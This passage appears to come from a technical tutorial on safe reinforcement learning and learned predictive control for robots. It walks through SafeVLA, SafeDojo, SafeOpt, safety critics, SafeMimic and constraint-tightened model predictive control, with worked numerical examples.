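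In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO more widely in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that move to goals, press buttons and push boxes among hazards. Algorithms that ignored the costs earned high rewards but often broke the rules. Simple Lagrangian methods kept the average cost close to the budget, while CPO usually exceeded it. The researchers attributed this to errors in CPO's approximations. Achiam had also worked on CPO, so the finding did not come from a rival group.

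Researchers are still improving these updates. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) reports better performance with tighter constraint enforcement than comparable methods, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's small steps. Work on large robot policies, however, has started from the simple Lagrangian method.

### SafeVLA: a cost budget for a large robot policy

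In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to SPOC, a pretrained VLA model that had learned household tasks from simulated demonstrations. Their simulated robot has a wheeled base, an arm and two cameras, and it chooses among 20 actions, such as moving the base by 20 cm. Its tasks, called Safety-CHORES, are to find an object, pick one up, or do both, in homes from a collection of 150,000 computer-generated scenes.

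They wrote a short program to detect each of five kinds of violation. The robot incurs a cost if it

- collides in a tight corner, where little of the surrounding floor is reachable;
- hits an object that is out of view now but appeared in recent images;
- disturbs something in a cluster of movable objects while touching the cluster;
- upsets an unstable object, such as a knife at the edge of a table;
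- touches anything on a list of dangerous equipment.

To find unstable objects, the program pushes every object in the scene with a force of 0.2 newtons, records which ones move, and restores the scene. Each violation has a cost of 1. When a violation consists of a sequence of events, the cost is added at the last step. During training, the algorithm sums the five costs and applies one multiplier to the total, so a falling knife counts the same as a bumped door.

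Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of the cost at which FLaRe, a method that trains the same starting policy for task success alone, had settled. On the navigation task, this is about 2.3 violations per run. The budget is therefore based on how an unsafe policy behaves, not on what a household would accept. Training took 15 million steps, or 25 million for the combined task. On navigation, the cost fell below the budget within about a million steps and stayed there, while the multiplier took much longer to settle. Exceeding the budget for a million steps is harmless in simulation, but training on a real robot would need safe exploration, which limits harm during training.

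The table gives the success rate and the average number of violations per run, in homes that the policy had not seen in training.

| Method | Find an object | Pick up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.85 | 92.8%, 0.37 | 63.7%, 8.08 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.36 | 91.2%, 7.08 | 60.5%, 43.36 |
| FLaRe with costs subtracted from the reward | 75.0%, 4.76 | 91.8%, 7.50 | 45.0%, 18.19 |
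| SPOC, the starting policy | 43.0%, 13.50 | 86.0%, 10.29 | 14.0%, 13.97 |

Added up over the three tasks, violations fell by 83.58% from FLaRe's level. The gains in success are a few percentage points on 171 to 200 homes per task and could be chance, but at least the constraint didn't obviously make the robot worse at its job. Subtracting the costs from the reward did much less on all three tasks and hurt success badly on two of them. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed penalties, and none that met the budget matched the success rate of the adaptive multiplier. Even so, the policy commits about eight violations each time it fetches an object. (A second table in the paper puts this figure at 8.98.)

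The constraint made an especially large difference when the robot could not succeed. On instructions designed to be nearly impossible, FLaRe's policy averaged 71.68 violations per run, many of them repeated collisions, while the constrained policy averaged 2.20. Zhang and colleagues also argue that safety had become largely independent of success, because the correlation between cost and success weakened from −0.39 to −0.18 and was no longer significant at the 1% level. With a p-value of 0.014, however, the correlation was still significant at the more usual 5% level.

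They also tried other ways of updating the multiplier, including a PID update, which depends on how quickly the overshoot is changing as well as on its size. The PID update lowered the cost of navigation slightly, to 1.64, but raised the cost of picking up from 0.37 to 2.27.

All these figures come from simulation. Zhang and colleagues also ran a policy on a real two-armed robot, which picked up objects and avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation. They published videos but no success rates or counts of violations, so the trial shows that the transfer is possible but gives little evidence of how often it works. The policy also received much cleaner input than raw images, because a pretrained vision model converted the robot's camera images into object positions.

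### SafeDojo: predicting the cost

SafeVLA detects violations with programs that need a simulator to report every contact. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains the policy inside a video world model that predicts camera images and the chance of a collision. *SafeDreamer* (2023) combined a world model with Lagrangian methods and reached nearly zero cost using camera images on a successor to Safety Gym. *SafeDojo* extends the idea to VLA models.

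Its world model is a general video generator further trained on 1,500 simulated robot runs for each group of four tasks, half of them with collisions. The policy and world model together generate 16 different runs from one starting image. The policy proposes eight actions at a time, and the world model predicts the resulting video. One network scores each frame for task success. Another uses the world model's internal representation and the proposed actions to estimate the probability of touching an obstacle at each step.

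A run's cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a long stretch of harmless motion cannot dilute a few dangerous moments. The algorithm then standardises rewards and costs separately across the group of 16 runs. It reinforces runs with a high standardised reward minus $\lambda$ times standardised cost, and adjusts $\lambda$ to hold the average cost at 0.2.

*SafeDojo* tests its policy on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles that comes from *VLSA* (2025). With obstacles near the target, as in training, the policy completed the task without touching an obstacle in 53.25% of runs, compared with 45% for SafeVLA's method on the same base model and 39% for the base model alone. With obstacles further away but in the robot's path, an arrangement not used in training, the policy's advantage over SafeVLA's method almost disappeared (49.62% against 49.50%).

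The improvement in the first setting came mostly from completing more tasks. Averaged over the 16 tasks, the robot avoided all contact in about 73% of runs, compared with 71% for SafeVLA's method and 64% for the base model. The robot still hit something in more than a quarter of its runs, even though the predicted cost of the policy chosen for testing was 0.101, about half the budget of 0.2. *SafeDojo* cautions that meeting this budget does not establish that the policy satisfies the original constraint in deployment.

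The results on a real Franka arm are better. With a box in the way, the method completed 70% of trials without touching the box, compared with 36% for SafeVLA's method and 10% for the base model. Each method had ten trials on each of five tasks, and the training used no unsafe data from real robots. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but five tasks with the same kind of obstacle are a narrow test.

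The multiplier $\lambda$ was meant to replace a hand-picked penalty, but it still needed tuning by hand. On one simulated task, starting it at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 gave safe completion rates of 38%, 58% and 26%. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, which left the update rule little time to correct a bad starting value. Even if the predicted cost were zero throughout, $\lambda$ would fall by only 0.01 per update and need 40 updates to get from 0.6 to 0.2. In another test on that task, fixing the multiplier lowered safe completion only from 48% to 46%. Over such a short training run, $\lambda$ behaves much like a fixed penalty chosen by hand.

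### What a budget on the average misses

*VLSA* objects that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective, and that nothing in the finished policy enforces a boundary while the robot is running. This is true of both methods, because they use the cost only in training and the robot then runs an ordinary policy with no budget to check. *Parallels Between VLA Model Post-Training and Human Motor Learning* (2025), a review of ways to refine VLA models, adds that such a policy's behaviour is hard to predict in rare or unfamiliar situations.

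As with the spill penalty, rare harm has little influence on training. A violation that happens once in a thousand runs adds only 0.001 to SafeVLA's average of 1.85 on the navigation task, and it would probably not appear in 200 test runs. Zhang and colleagues report that their policy's highest total in a single run was about 1/35 of FLaRe's, and that no run exceeded 10 violations. (This probably refers to navigation, since the average for fetching is already around 8.) But these totals count violations without measuring their severity, so a run in which the robot topples one knife onto a child has a total of 1.

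One remedy is to limit the average cost over the worst runs, called the *conditional value at risk*, which Zhang and colleagues list as future work. In the example with the fast and slow ways, a limit of 1 on the average cost of the worst quarter of runs would allow the fast way in one run out of 16, for an average reward of 6.25. Runs with the full cost of 4 would be four times rarer, but they would still occur.

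Every version also depends on someone labelling the costs. No one can push every object in a real kitchen to see which ones are unstable and then restore the room. *ShieldVLA* (2026), which fine-tunes VLA models using a learned estimate of where the robot can operate safely, identifies the lack of step-by-step safety labels as a difficulty and uses safety scores from a vision-language model instead. *SafeDojo* needs collision labels only for its initial data, but those labels record only whether contact occurred, so its arm would incur the same cost for brushing a cardboard box as for striking it hard.

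The learned behaviour depends on the training scenes as much as on the constraint. When Zhang and colleagues repeated SafeVLA's training in simplified one-room scenes without the deliberately hazardous features, violations in the navigation task rose from 1.85 to 5.01 per run and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Although the algorithm was the same, the resulting policy was slightly less safe than one trained in the full set of scenes with costs subtracted from the reward.

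It is less certain how far the lessons carry over to new situations. The constrained policy did well in a test with 81 other types of scene, including shops and hospitals, averaging 1.0 violation per run against 10.5 for FLaRe. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 propose five new kinds of violation, such as hitting a wall or getting stuck in a doorway, and the policy committed far fewer of those too. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original five rules already covered at least 95% of the events in each new category. Changes in appearance alone had mixed effects. When the task was to fetch an object, new colours on the walls, floors and doors raised the average from about 9 to 15.3 violations per run, while new lighting slightly lowered it.

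## Staying safe while the robot learns

A policy can satisfy its safety constraint by the end of training and still have done a lot of damage along the way. Suppose two copies of the wheeled robot spend a week learning to park. One hits the wall 300 times in the first two days and then stops hitting it. The other never hits the wall but still parks rather slowly at the end of the week. A test of the finished policies would favour the first robot, even though its collisions may have damaged the wall.

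*Safe exploration* means limiting harm during training itself. García and Fernández place most of this work in the second branch of their 2015 survey, which covers changes to exploration. They also point out that some learning algorithms rely on being able to get from any state to any other. That assumption fails for a helicopter that can't recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restricted exploration to policies that can return to the starting state with a user-chosen probability.

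### Help from a teacher

Many reinforcement learning algorithms store an estimate of the return for each action in each state. The simplest way to make training safer is to start with sensible estimates instead of random ones. García and Fernández report that Song and colleagues did this for a simulated robot on a grid and drastically reduced how often it moved into obstacles. The protection fades as training goes on, because exploration leads to states for which the starting estimates contain no information.

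Demonstrations are more useful if the algorithm learns the dynamics from them instead of just copying the actions. Abbeel and colleagues recorded a teacher flying a helicopter, fitted a dynamics model to the recordings, and computed a policy in the model before flying it on the real helicopter. The learner can outperform its teacher this way, but the model is still unreliable in states that the demonstrations don't cover.

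A teacher who stays available during training can help with those states. In Clouse's 1997 method, the learner requests advice when its estimates for all the actions are close together. This works badly in a maze, where a wrong turn adds only a few steps and the estimates are always close. More dangerously, the learner can also fail to request advice when it needs it. An arm that has not yet spilled anything would value the route over the laptop at 6 points and the detour at 4. Because these estimates are far apart, the arm would carry water over the laptop without requesting advice.

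Alternatively, the teacher decides when to step in. Vidal and colleagues gave a person a wireless joystick with a button that punishes the robot and hands over control. The person moves the robot somewhere suitable and presses a second button to let it continue. Such takeovers are also evidence of the rule the person has in mind, but this method uses them only to punish and rescue the robot. García and Fernández note that these methods have no rule for when to intervene and need someone to watch constantly. If the person needs half a second to press the button, the wheeled robot covers another half metre at full speed, so the person has to start reacting 1.5 metres from the wall instead of 1 metre.

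Rosenstein and Barto's robot blends the learner's exploratory action $a_E$ with the teacher's action $a_T$ by carrying out $k\,a_E + (1-k)\,a_T$, where $k$ sets how much autonomy the learner has. But a blend of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the teacher steers left around a chair and the learner steers right, the average drives the robot into the chair.

An algorithm without a teacher can estimate the risk of its actions as it learns. Gehring and Precup measured how much the outcome of each action in each state differed from the learner's predictions, and steered it toward actions with predictable outcomes. They applied this successfully to simulated helicopter hovering. But the risk estimates also have to be learned, so they give little protection early in training.

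### Exploring close to familiar states

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) combined several of these ideas in one algorithm. The algorithm needs a *baseline policy* that is safe but not very good, such as a hand-written controller that parks a car by a long route.

The algorithm starts by copying the baseline. It stores states, each with the action to take there. If a new state lies within a distance $\theta$ of a stored one, it counts as known, and the robot carries out the stored action. Otherwise the baseline takes over, and the algorithm stores the new state with the baseline's action. As a rule of thumb, $\theta$ is the average distance between successive states when the baseline controls the robot.

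This selective memory worked much better than storing everything. On the helicopter task, a copy based on 600,000 state-action pairs from 100 baseline flights crashed continually, while one built by the selective method, limited to about 50,000 pairs, hovered without crashing. This is probably because the copy was flying while the selective method collected its data. The copy's small errors led it into new states, and the data included the baseline's recoveries from them. Flights by the baseline alone contain few such states.

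In the next stage, the algorithm looks for improvements by adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the stored actions. The baseline still takes over in unknown states. A new action replaces the stored one only if it turned out better than expected and its run scored close to the best so far.

The noise level $\sigma$ controls the trade-off between safety and improvement. On a simulated parking task with 500 attempts, $\sigma = 0.0009$ caused no collisions, but parking hardly improved. At $\sigma = 0.09$, the car learned a shorter route around the obstacle and its average reward was about 6.1 per attempt, compared with 4.75 for the baseline, but it hit something in about 79 of the 500 attempts. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.9 caused more collisions and lowered the reward.

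The designer doesn't know the useful range of $\sigma$ beforehand. García and Fernández suggest starting with a very low value and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high, so the search for a safe setting may itself cause damage. The absence of collisions also depended on the amount of noise in the car's steering. When they tripled that noise, the car collided repeatedly even at $\sigma = 0$.

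In their survey three years later, García and Fernández criticised their own hand-over rule because the baseline may take control too late if it waits until the state is unfamiliar. Their later version makes a hand-over gradually more likely as the robot moves away from known states. But distance to a stored state is still only a stand-in for danger, since the wheeled robot may be able to stop from one state but not from another that is almost identical.

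### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

Instead of asking only whether a situation is familiar, an algorithm can predict how safe an untried choice will be and how wrong the prediction might be. A *Gaussian process* does this for an unknown function. It treats the function's values at different inputs as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. The designer specifies their covariance with a *kernel* $k(a,a')$, which is high when the values at $a$ and $a'$ should be similar. After measurements $y$ at some inputs, the prediction at a new input $a$ has mean and variance

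$$\mu(a)=\mathbf k^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad s^2(a)=k(a,a)-\mathbf k^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf k,$$

where $K$ contains the covariances among the measured inputs, $\mathbf k$ those between the measured inputs and $a$, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. (These formulas assume that the mean is zero before any data arrive.) The lower and upper *confidence bounds* are $\mu(a)-\beta s(a)$ and $\mu(a)+\beta s(a)$. A larger $\beta$ gives more cautious bounds.

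For example, suppose one number, the gain, sets how late and how sharply the wheeled robot brakes. A higher gain makes parking quicker but brings the robot closer to the wall. Let $g(a)$ be the room in centimetres that remains, at the robot's closest approach, before it crosses the 20 cm line. The rule is $g(a)\ge 0$, so the sign is the opposite of the constraint $c$. The designer expects values of $g$ to be around 10 cm in size and uses the kernel

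$$k(a,a') = 100\,e^{-(a-a')^2/(2\ell^2)},$$

with a *length scale* $\ell$ of 0.5. Roughly, this means that gains much less than 0.5 apart should give similar results.

The robot makes one run at a gain of 1.0, which the designer knows is safe, and has 15 cm to spare. If measurement noise is negligible, the prediction at another gain $a$ has mean $15\rho$ and standard deviation $10\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho=e^{-(a-1)^2/(2\ell^2)}$. With $\beta=2$, the lower bound is at least zero when $\rho\ge 0.8$, which covers gains from about 0.67 to 1.33.

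### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries only settings whose lower bound clears the safety threshold. Each result may raise the lower bounds of more settings above that threshold. Among the safe settings, the algorithm considers those that could still be the best and those that could enlarge the safe set if the run went as well as the upper bound allows. It then tests the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

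If the wheeled robot's gain can change only in steps of 0.1, the widest gaps are at the edges of the safe set, 0.7 and 1.3. If SafeOpt tests 1.3 and the robot has 9 cm to spare, the predictions change as follows.

| Gain | Mean and lower bound after the run at 1.0 | Mean and lower bound after the run at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12.5 cm, 1.5 cm | measured: 9 cm |
| 1.4 | 10.9 cm, −2.9 cm | 6.5 cm, 4.4 cm |
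| 1.5 | 9.1 cm, −6.8 cm | 4.2 cm, −0.6 cm |

A gain of 1.4 is now allowed because the prediction has become much more certain, even though the predicted safety margin has shrunk. A gain of 1.5 narrowly fails the safety test, although it would probably be safe.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 quadrotor. SafeOpt tuned two gains that determine how the drone moves to a new position 1 metre away. Some of the 10,000 combinations in the search grid would certainly have crashed it. The search started from a stable but sluggish controller and found a smooth, fast one after 30 five-second experiments. None of the settings it tried fell below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same kind of model but no safety condition,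 would have begun with a setting that makes the drone unstable.

In this experiment, "safe" meant that performance stayed above a minimum, because an unstable drone scores badly. But a controller can score well and still be unsafe. One with high gains, for example, may follow its path closely on average but overshoot or demand more than the motors can deliver. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, therefore modelled each safety rule as a separate unknown function and allowed a setting only if the lower bound for every rule cleared its threshold. They again tested the method on a quadrotor. The model can also include conditions the robot doesn't control, such as battery level or a flying speed set by the user, so the algorithm can apply what it learns at one speed to another.

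Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, with high probability every setting the algorithm tries satisfies every rule. This guarantee is much stronger than a limit on average cost, but each of those assumptions can fail.

The unknown function must be as smooth as the kernel implies. If the designer of the wheeled robot had used a length scale of 1 instead of 0.5, the single run at 1.0 would have made gains up to 1.6 look safe. Suppose the robot in fact crosses the line at 1.5. It could then break the rule on its second run, with a lower bound that promised 1.5 cm to spare. A shorter length scale is safer but requires more runs. In the proof, the multiplier for the bounds is

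$$\beta = B+4\sigma_n\sqrt{\gamma+1+\ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $B$ limits how large and irregular the function may be, as measured by the kernel, $\gamma$ is the most information that the measurements could have given so far, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure over the whole search. Without noise, $\beta$ equals $B$. Using $\beta=2$, as in the 2015 drone experiments, is therefore a guess about a property of the function that nobody has measured.

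Large measurement errors must also be very unlikely. If the first run left only 5 cm but a faulty sensor reported 15 cm, the algorithm would allow gains up to 1.3, when the correct reading would have allowed only 1.1. Someone must also supply a safe starting setting, because the algorithm assumes that setting is safe without checking. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a simulation or knowledge of the task to find one.

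Even when all this holds, SafeOpt finds only the best setting it can reach safely. If gains between 1.5 and 2.5 are unsafe but 3 would be excellent, the robot will never try 3. The method also doesn't scale easily. With 100 values per gain, two gains have 10,000 combinations, but an arm with seven joints and one gain per joint has $10^{14}$. Searching all the weights of a neural network this way is infeasible. A related approach applies the confidence bounds to the dynamics, so that a predictive controller can explore using plans that satisfy the constraints.

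### Safety critics and recovery policies

For larger policies, researchers often train a second network, a *safety critic*, to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. If the estimate for the proposed action exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the robot does something else. In many systems, a *recovery policy*, used only to return the robot to safety, then takes over. It serves the same purpose as the baseline in the 2012 algorithm, but it is triggered by predicted danger instead of unfamiliarity.

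The critic has to look far enough ahead. At 1.05 metres from the wall and 1 m/s, the wheeled robot doesn't touch the wall in the next tenth of a second, whether it brakes or not. But if it doesn't brake, it will be 0.95 metres away at full speed and unable to stop. If it brakes fully, it will be 0.9525 metres away at 0.95 m/s, with a stopping distance of 0.9025 metres. The estimates can take this into account through the recursion

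$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\mathbb E\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action taken there. The result depends on which policy chooses $a'$. If a reckless task policy stays in control, almost every state near the wall is dangerous, whereas a recovery policy that brakes at once makes many of them safe.

Unlike SafeOpt's bounds, a critic's estimate comes without a proof. The network also needs examples of failure to learn from, but safe exploration is meant to avoid collecting those on the real robot.

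### Exploring only along permitted motions

If the designer already has the constraint as an equation, the robot can explore without trying forbidden motions at all. Robot air hockey is a good example. The arm slides a mallet over a table and must neither lift it nor press it into the surface. Let $h(q)$ be the mallet's height above the table when the joints are at angles $q$. The joint positions with $h(q)=0$ form a surface in the space of all joint positions, called the *constraint manifold*. To stay on it, the joint velocities $\dot q$ must satisfy

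$$J(q)\,\dot q=0,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of $h$ with respect to each joint angle.

If an arm has two joints and $J=(0.6,\;0.2)$ at its current position, a velocity of 1 in the first joint raises the mallet at a rate of 0.6, and a velocity of −3 in the second lowers it at the same rate. The permitted velocities are therefore the multiples of $(1,-3)$. The policy chooses one number, the multiple, and any choice, even a random one, keeps the mallet at the same height. With seven joints, the same equation leaves the policy six numbers to choose. The permitted directions change as the arm moves, so small errors add up, and the controller adds a correction that pulls the arm back to $h(q)=0$.

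Limits such as the edge of the table are inequalities, which the method can turn into equations by adding a variable for the remaining margin. The controller then restricts how fast this margin may shrink. If the maximum rate per second is twice the margin, the mallet may approach the edge at up to 20 cm/s when it is 10 cm away, but only at up to 2 cm/s when it is 1 cm away.

Using equations to rule out forbidden motions makes random exploration much less dangerous from the first attempt, and the learner wastes no trials on those motions. But the designer must know the equations and their derivatives, and the motors must follow the commanded velocities closely. The approach suits a flat table in a known position. It doesn't help prevent the robot from spilling a cup of water unless somebody first writes an equation for the spill.

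### What simulation solves, and what returns on hardware

Researchers now train many policies in simulation, as with SafeVLA. Safe exploration is unnecessary during that stage of training, and limiting the simulated robot's exploration would only slow its learning.

The problem returns when the robot has to adapt to something the simulator got wrong or left out. Berkenkamp and colleagues could not just compute the best gains for their drone, because they had no model of the manufacturer's onboard controller or the system's delays. A household robot will encounter furniture, hinges and tasks that no simulation included.

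In *SafeMimic*, Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with a wheeled, two-armed robot that learns a household task from a single video of a person. The system divides the video into segments, such as walking to the fridge or opening its door, using a vision-language model and programs that track the person's body and hands. The robot then tries motions similar to the person's. It has to experiment on the real furniture because its arm doesn't move like a human arm, and a grasp that works for a person may leave the robot unable to finish.

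Safety critics need failures to learn from, so Bahety and colleagues trained theirs in simulation, with one critic for each type of failure, including collisions, excessive force, joint limits and losing hold of an object. Before each motion, the robot samples several candidates, takes the highest value from any critic as each candidate's predicted risk, and picks the candidate with the lowest risk. If every candidate's risk is above the threshold, the robot follows a very simple recovery policy of reversing its last action and trying another way. If this doesn't help after 50 actions, it goes back further and changes its grasp.

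The critic, as defined, evaluates only the state that follows the action. That may be enough for an arm that moves in short steps, but the wheeled robot at full speed would need an earlier warning.

On seven tasks, including loading an oven and wiping a whiteboard, a human observer judged 0.6% of the robot's actions unsafe when it explored with the critics, compared with 14.2% without them. This is a relative reduction of about 96%; the 13.6% reduction that Bahety and colleagues report is the difference in percentage points. The robot completed each task in two to five of its five attempts. When it followed the person's motions without exploring, it never completed a whole task, with or without the critics. The critics also rejected some safe actions, which lowered success in parts of that comparison.

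The same simulated data were much less useful for training a policy directly. When policies imitated the safe actions or the successful runs in simulation, about 10% of their actions on the real robot were still unsafe, and they often failed. So a general sense of what goes wrong may be easier to transfer than the skill for a particular task, at least with a small amount of noisy data.

An unsafe rate of 0.6% per action is still high for a home. If unsafe actions were independent, a series of 50 actions would have about a 26% chance of including at least one. Learning each manipulation segment takes around 15 minutes, long enough for such series to be common. The robot remembers what worked, which reduced exploratory actions in later attempts by up to 67% on the tasks tested.

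The critics cover only the failures that Bahety and colleagues listed beforehand, in scenes similar to the simulated ones. Backtracking reverses the robot's last motion, which can close a drawer again but cannot restore a dropped glass.

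## Learned models in predictive control

A robot with a model of its own dynamics can reject a dangerous sequence of actions without carrying it out. Model predictive control (MPC) does this at every step, making a new plan and carrying out only the first action. The quality of the plans depends on the model, so researchers use data to improve the model and to estimate how reliable it is.

### A plan that the robot can always continue

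When the robot is in state $x(k)$ at time $k$, the controller solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\; l_f(x_N)+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} l(x_i,u_i)$$

subject to

$$x_0=x(k),\qquad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\qquad u_i\in U,\qquad x_i\in X,\qquad x_N\in X_f.$$

As before, the $l$ terms are the task cost. The sets $U$ and $X$ contain the permitted actions and states. The number of steps $N$ is the *horizon*. The *terminal set* $X_f$ contains the states in which a plan may end.

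The terminal set matters because the controller ignores everything beyond the horizon. Suppose the wheeled robot has to stay at least 20 cm from the wall and plans 10 steps, or one second, ahead. It is 1.1 metres from the wall and moving at 1 m/s. If it brakes fully for a second, it covers 75 cm and ends up 35 cm from the wall at 0.5 m/s. Every state in this plan obeys the rule, so a controller without a terminal set accepts it. But the robot needs another 25 cm to stop, which would leave it only 10 cm from the wall. A terminal set of states with $d \ge 0.2+v^2$ excludes this plan, because at 0.5 m/s the robot would have to be at least 45 cm away.

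This terminal set also gives the controller *recursive feasibility*, which means that if a valid plan exists now, another will exist at the next step. Suppose a plan has ten actions and ends in the terminal set. After the robot carries out the first action, the other nine still lead there. The controller can add full braking as a new tenth action, because a robot that brakes fully from any state in the terminal set stays in it. This plan is always available, though the optimiser may find a better one.

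A smaller terminal set requires a longer horizon. For example, if a robot takes two seconds to stop from full speed and every plan must end at a standstill, no one-second plan is feasible at full speed, even 100 metres from a wall.

All of this assumes that the robot ends up where the model predicts. If it ends up 5 cm closer to the wall, the rest of the plan may no longer be valid.

### A known model with a learned correction

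Hewing and colleagues divide learning-based MPC into three categories. In the first, which includes most of the research, researchers use recorded data to improve the prediction model $f$. In the second, they learn other parts of the planning problem, such as the cost, the constraints or the terminal set. In the third, they use MPC as a *predictive safety filter*, which checks whether the robot would still have a safe plan after each action proposed by a separate learned controller.

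Researchers who learn the model usually keep the equations they have and learn only the error:

$$x_{i+1}=f_{\text{nom}}(x_i,u_i)+g(x_i,u_i)+w_i.$$

Here $f_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal model, $g$ is the unknown error and $w$ is random disturbance. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) lists what the equations for a robot arm tend to miss, including contact with the environment, wrong values for inertia or centres of mass, and changes caused by mechanical stress over time.

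Every step the robot takes provides a data point for $g$. If the equations predict that the wheeled robot will slow from 1 m/s to 0.95 m/s and it slows only to 0.96 m/s, the error at that speed and braking command is 0.01 m/s. A Gaussian process fitted to many such errors predicts the correction for new states and commands, with a standard deviation for each prediction. Hewing and colleagues point out the implicit assumption that the nominal model alone is good enough to control the robot safely while it collects the first data.

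A designer can also describe an unknown quantity with hard limits instead of probabilities. Suppose the robot's maximum deceleration is between 0.3 and 0.6 m/s², and measurements of it are wrong by at most 0.05. A reading of 0.45 narrows the range to 0.40–0.50, and a second reading of 0.52 narrows it to 0.47–0.50. The controller can then plan with 0.47 instead of 0.3, which shortens the stopping distance from full speed from 1.67 to 1.06 metres. Because each reading can only shrink the range, a plan that was safe for the old range is also safe for the new one.

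Statistical confidence intervals can shift as well as shrink, and each new 95% interval may have a 5% chance of missing the true value, so recursive feasibility is harder to prove. But with hard limits, a single measurement error larger than the designer allowed for can permanently exclude the true value.

In 2013, Aswani and colleagues proposed a controller that uses two models. As Hewing and colleagues describe it, the controller checks constraints with a simple linear model whose error has a fixed limit, and optimises performance with a learned model of any kind. A bad learned model can make the robot slow or clumsy but can't make it break a constraint. The drawback is that a good learned model doesn't let the robot go any closer to a wall, because the safety margin depends only on the linear model's error limit.

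### From prediction error to safety margin

Prediction errors accumulate along a plan. Suppose the wheeled robot now plans 25 steps ahead, and each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 cm to its predicted position. Since the variances of independent errors add up, the standard deviation after $i$ steps is $s_i=\sqrt{i}$ cm, which reaches 5 cm at the end of the plan. With *constraint tightening*, the controller plans with the average predicted distance $\bar d_i$ but keeps it away from the limit by a multiple of the standard deviation, for example

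$$\bar d_i \ge 0.2+2s_i.$$

If the last state in the plan has a standard deviation of 0.05 m and the safety margin is two standard deviations, that state must be 0.10 m further from the wall than the rule requires. The first state needs only 0.02 m extra. If more data halve the standard deviation of the last state to 0.025 m, its margin shrinks to 0.05 m.

More data can't remove the whole safety margin. If model error contributes 4 cm to the standard deviation and random bumps contribute 3 cm, the total is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$ cm. A perfect model would still leave the 3 cm from the bumps, so a margin of two standard deviations couldn't fall below 6 cm.

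For normally distributed errors, a factor of 2 keeps each predicted state within the limit with a probability of about 97.7%, while 99.9% requires a factor of 3.1. When there are several limits, the designer can divide the accepted risk among them. A six-joint arm with upper and lower limits on each joint's position and speed has 24 limits. If the accepted total risk is 5% per step, an equal split gives each limit about 0.2%, which requires a factor of about 2.9.

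If errors have a hard limit, the controller can instead keep the robot inside a *tube* around the plan. With an error of at most 1 cm per step, the robot could be 25 cm off course after 25 steps if it never corrected its path. But if a feedback rule removes half of any deviation at each step, the deviation never exceeds 2 cm, because half of 2 cm plus a new error of 1 cm is again 2 cm. The controller can therefore plan with every position limit tightened by 2 cm. It also has to reserve some braking for the corrections, so the plan can't use the full 0.5 m/s².

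### Experiments on arms, rough ground and race tracks

Carron, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Driven Model Predictive Control for Trajectory Tracking with a Robotic Arm*, tested a learned correction on a six-joint arm with springs in its joints, which make it harder to move precisely than a stiff industrial arm. An inner control loop used the arm's equations to calculate the motor torques. If those equations had been exact, the planner could have assumed that each joint would accelerate as commanded, independently of the others. Carron and colleagues trained a Gaussian process on the difference between this assumed motion and the arm's actual motion.

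The controller had no time to retrain the Gaussian process while running at around 1,000 steps per second. Carron and colleagues therefore trained it beforehand and added a constant offset, which the controller estimated from the latest measurements as the arm moved. The offset helps most when the robot has little or no earlier data for a motion.

Carron and colleagues' method reduced the root mean square tracking error by up to 53% compared with a standard PID controller, which reacts to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. It was also more accurate than two other MPC schemes and three learning-based ones. The method tightens the joint limits with the kind of margin described above. However, the 53% is a measure of accuracy, and an accurate arm can still break a limit if its planned path runs right along it.

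Newer experiments also mostly measure accuracy. *Data-Driven MPC with Data Selection* (2025) reports an average tracking error of 0.541° on a cable-driven flexible arm, compared with 1.418° for a PID controller. The tests included drawing letters, and the arm reached target positions to within about 2 mm on average. *Data-Driven Incremental Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports better tracking on a three-joint arm with a model simple enough to update at every step. The update gives older measurements less weight, at a rate that depends on how much the model's parameters are changing.

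On rough ground, wheel grip is often the hardest thing to model. *Robust Constrained Learning-Based NMPC Enabling Reliable Mobile Robot Path Tracking* (Ostafew, Schoellig and Barfoot, 2016) addresses path following for off-road robots. Carron and colleagues describe this line of work as using a Gaussian process to improve a kinematic model, which relates commands to motion without calculating forces. The controller uses a *sigma-point transform* to predict how uncertainty grows. It picks a few representative states, runs each through the model, and computes a new average and spread from the results.

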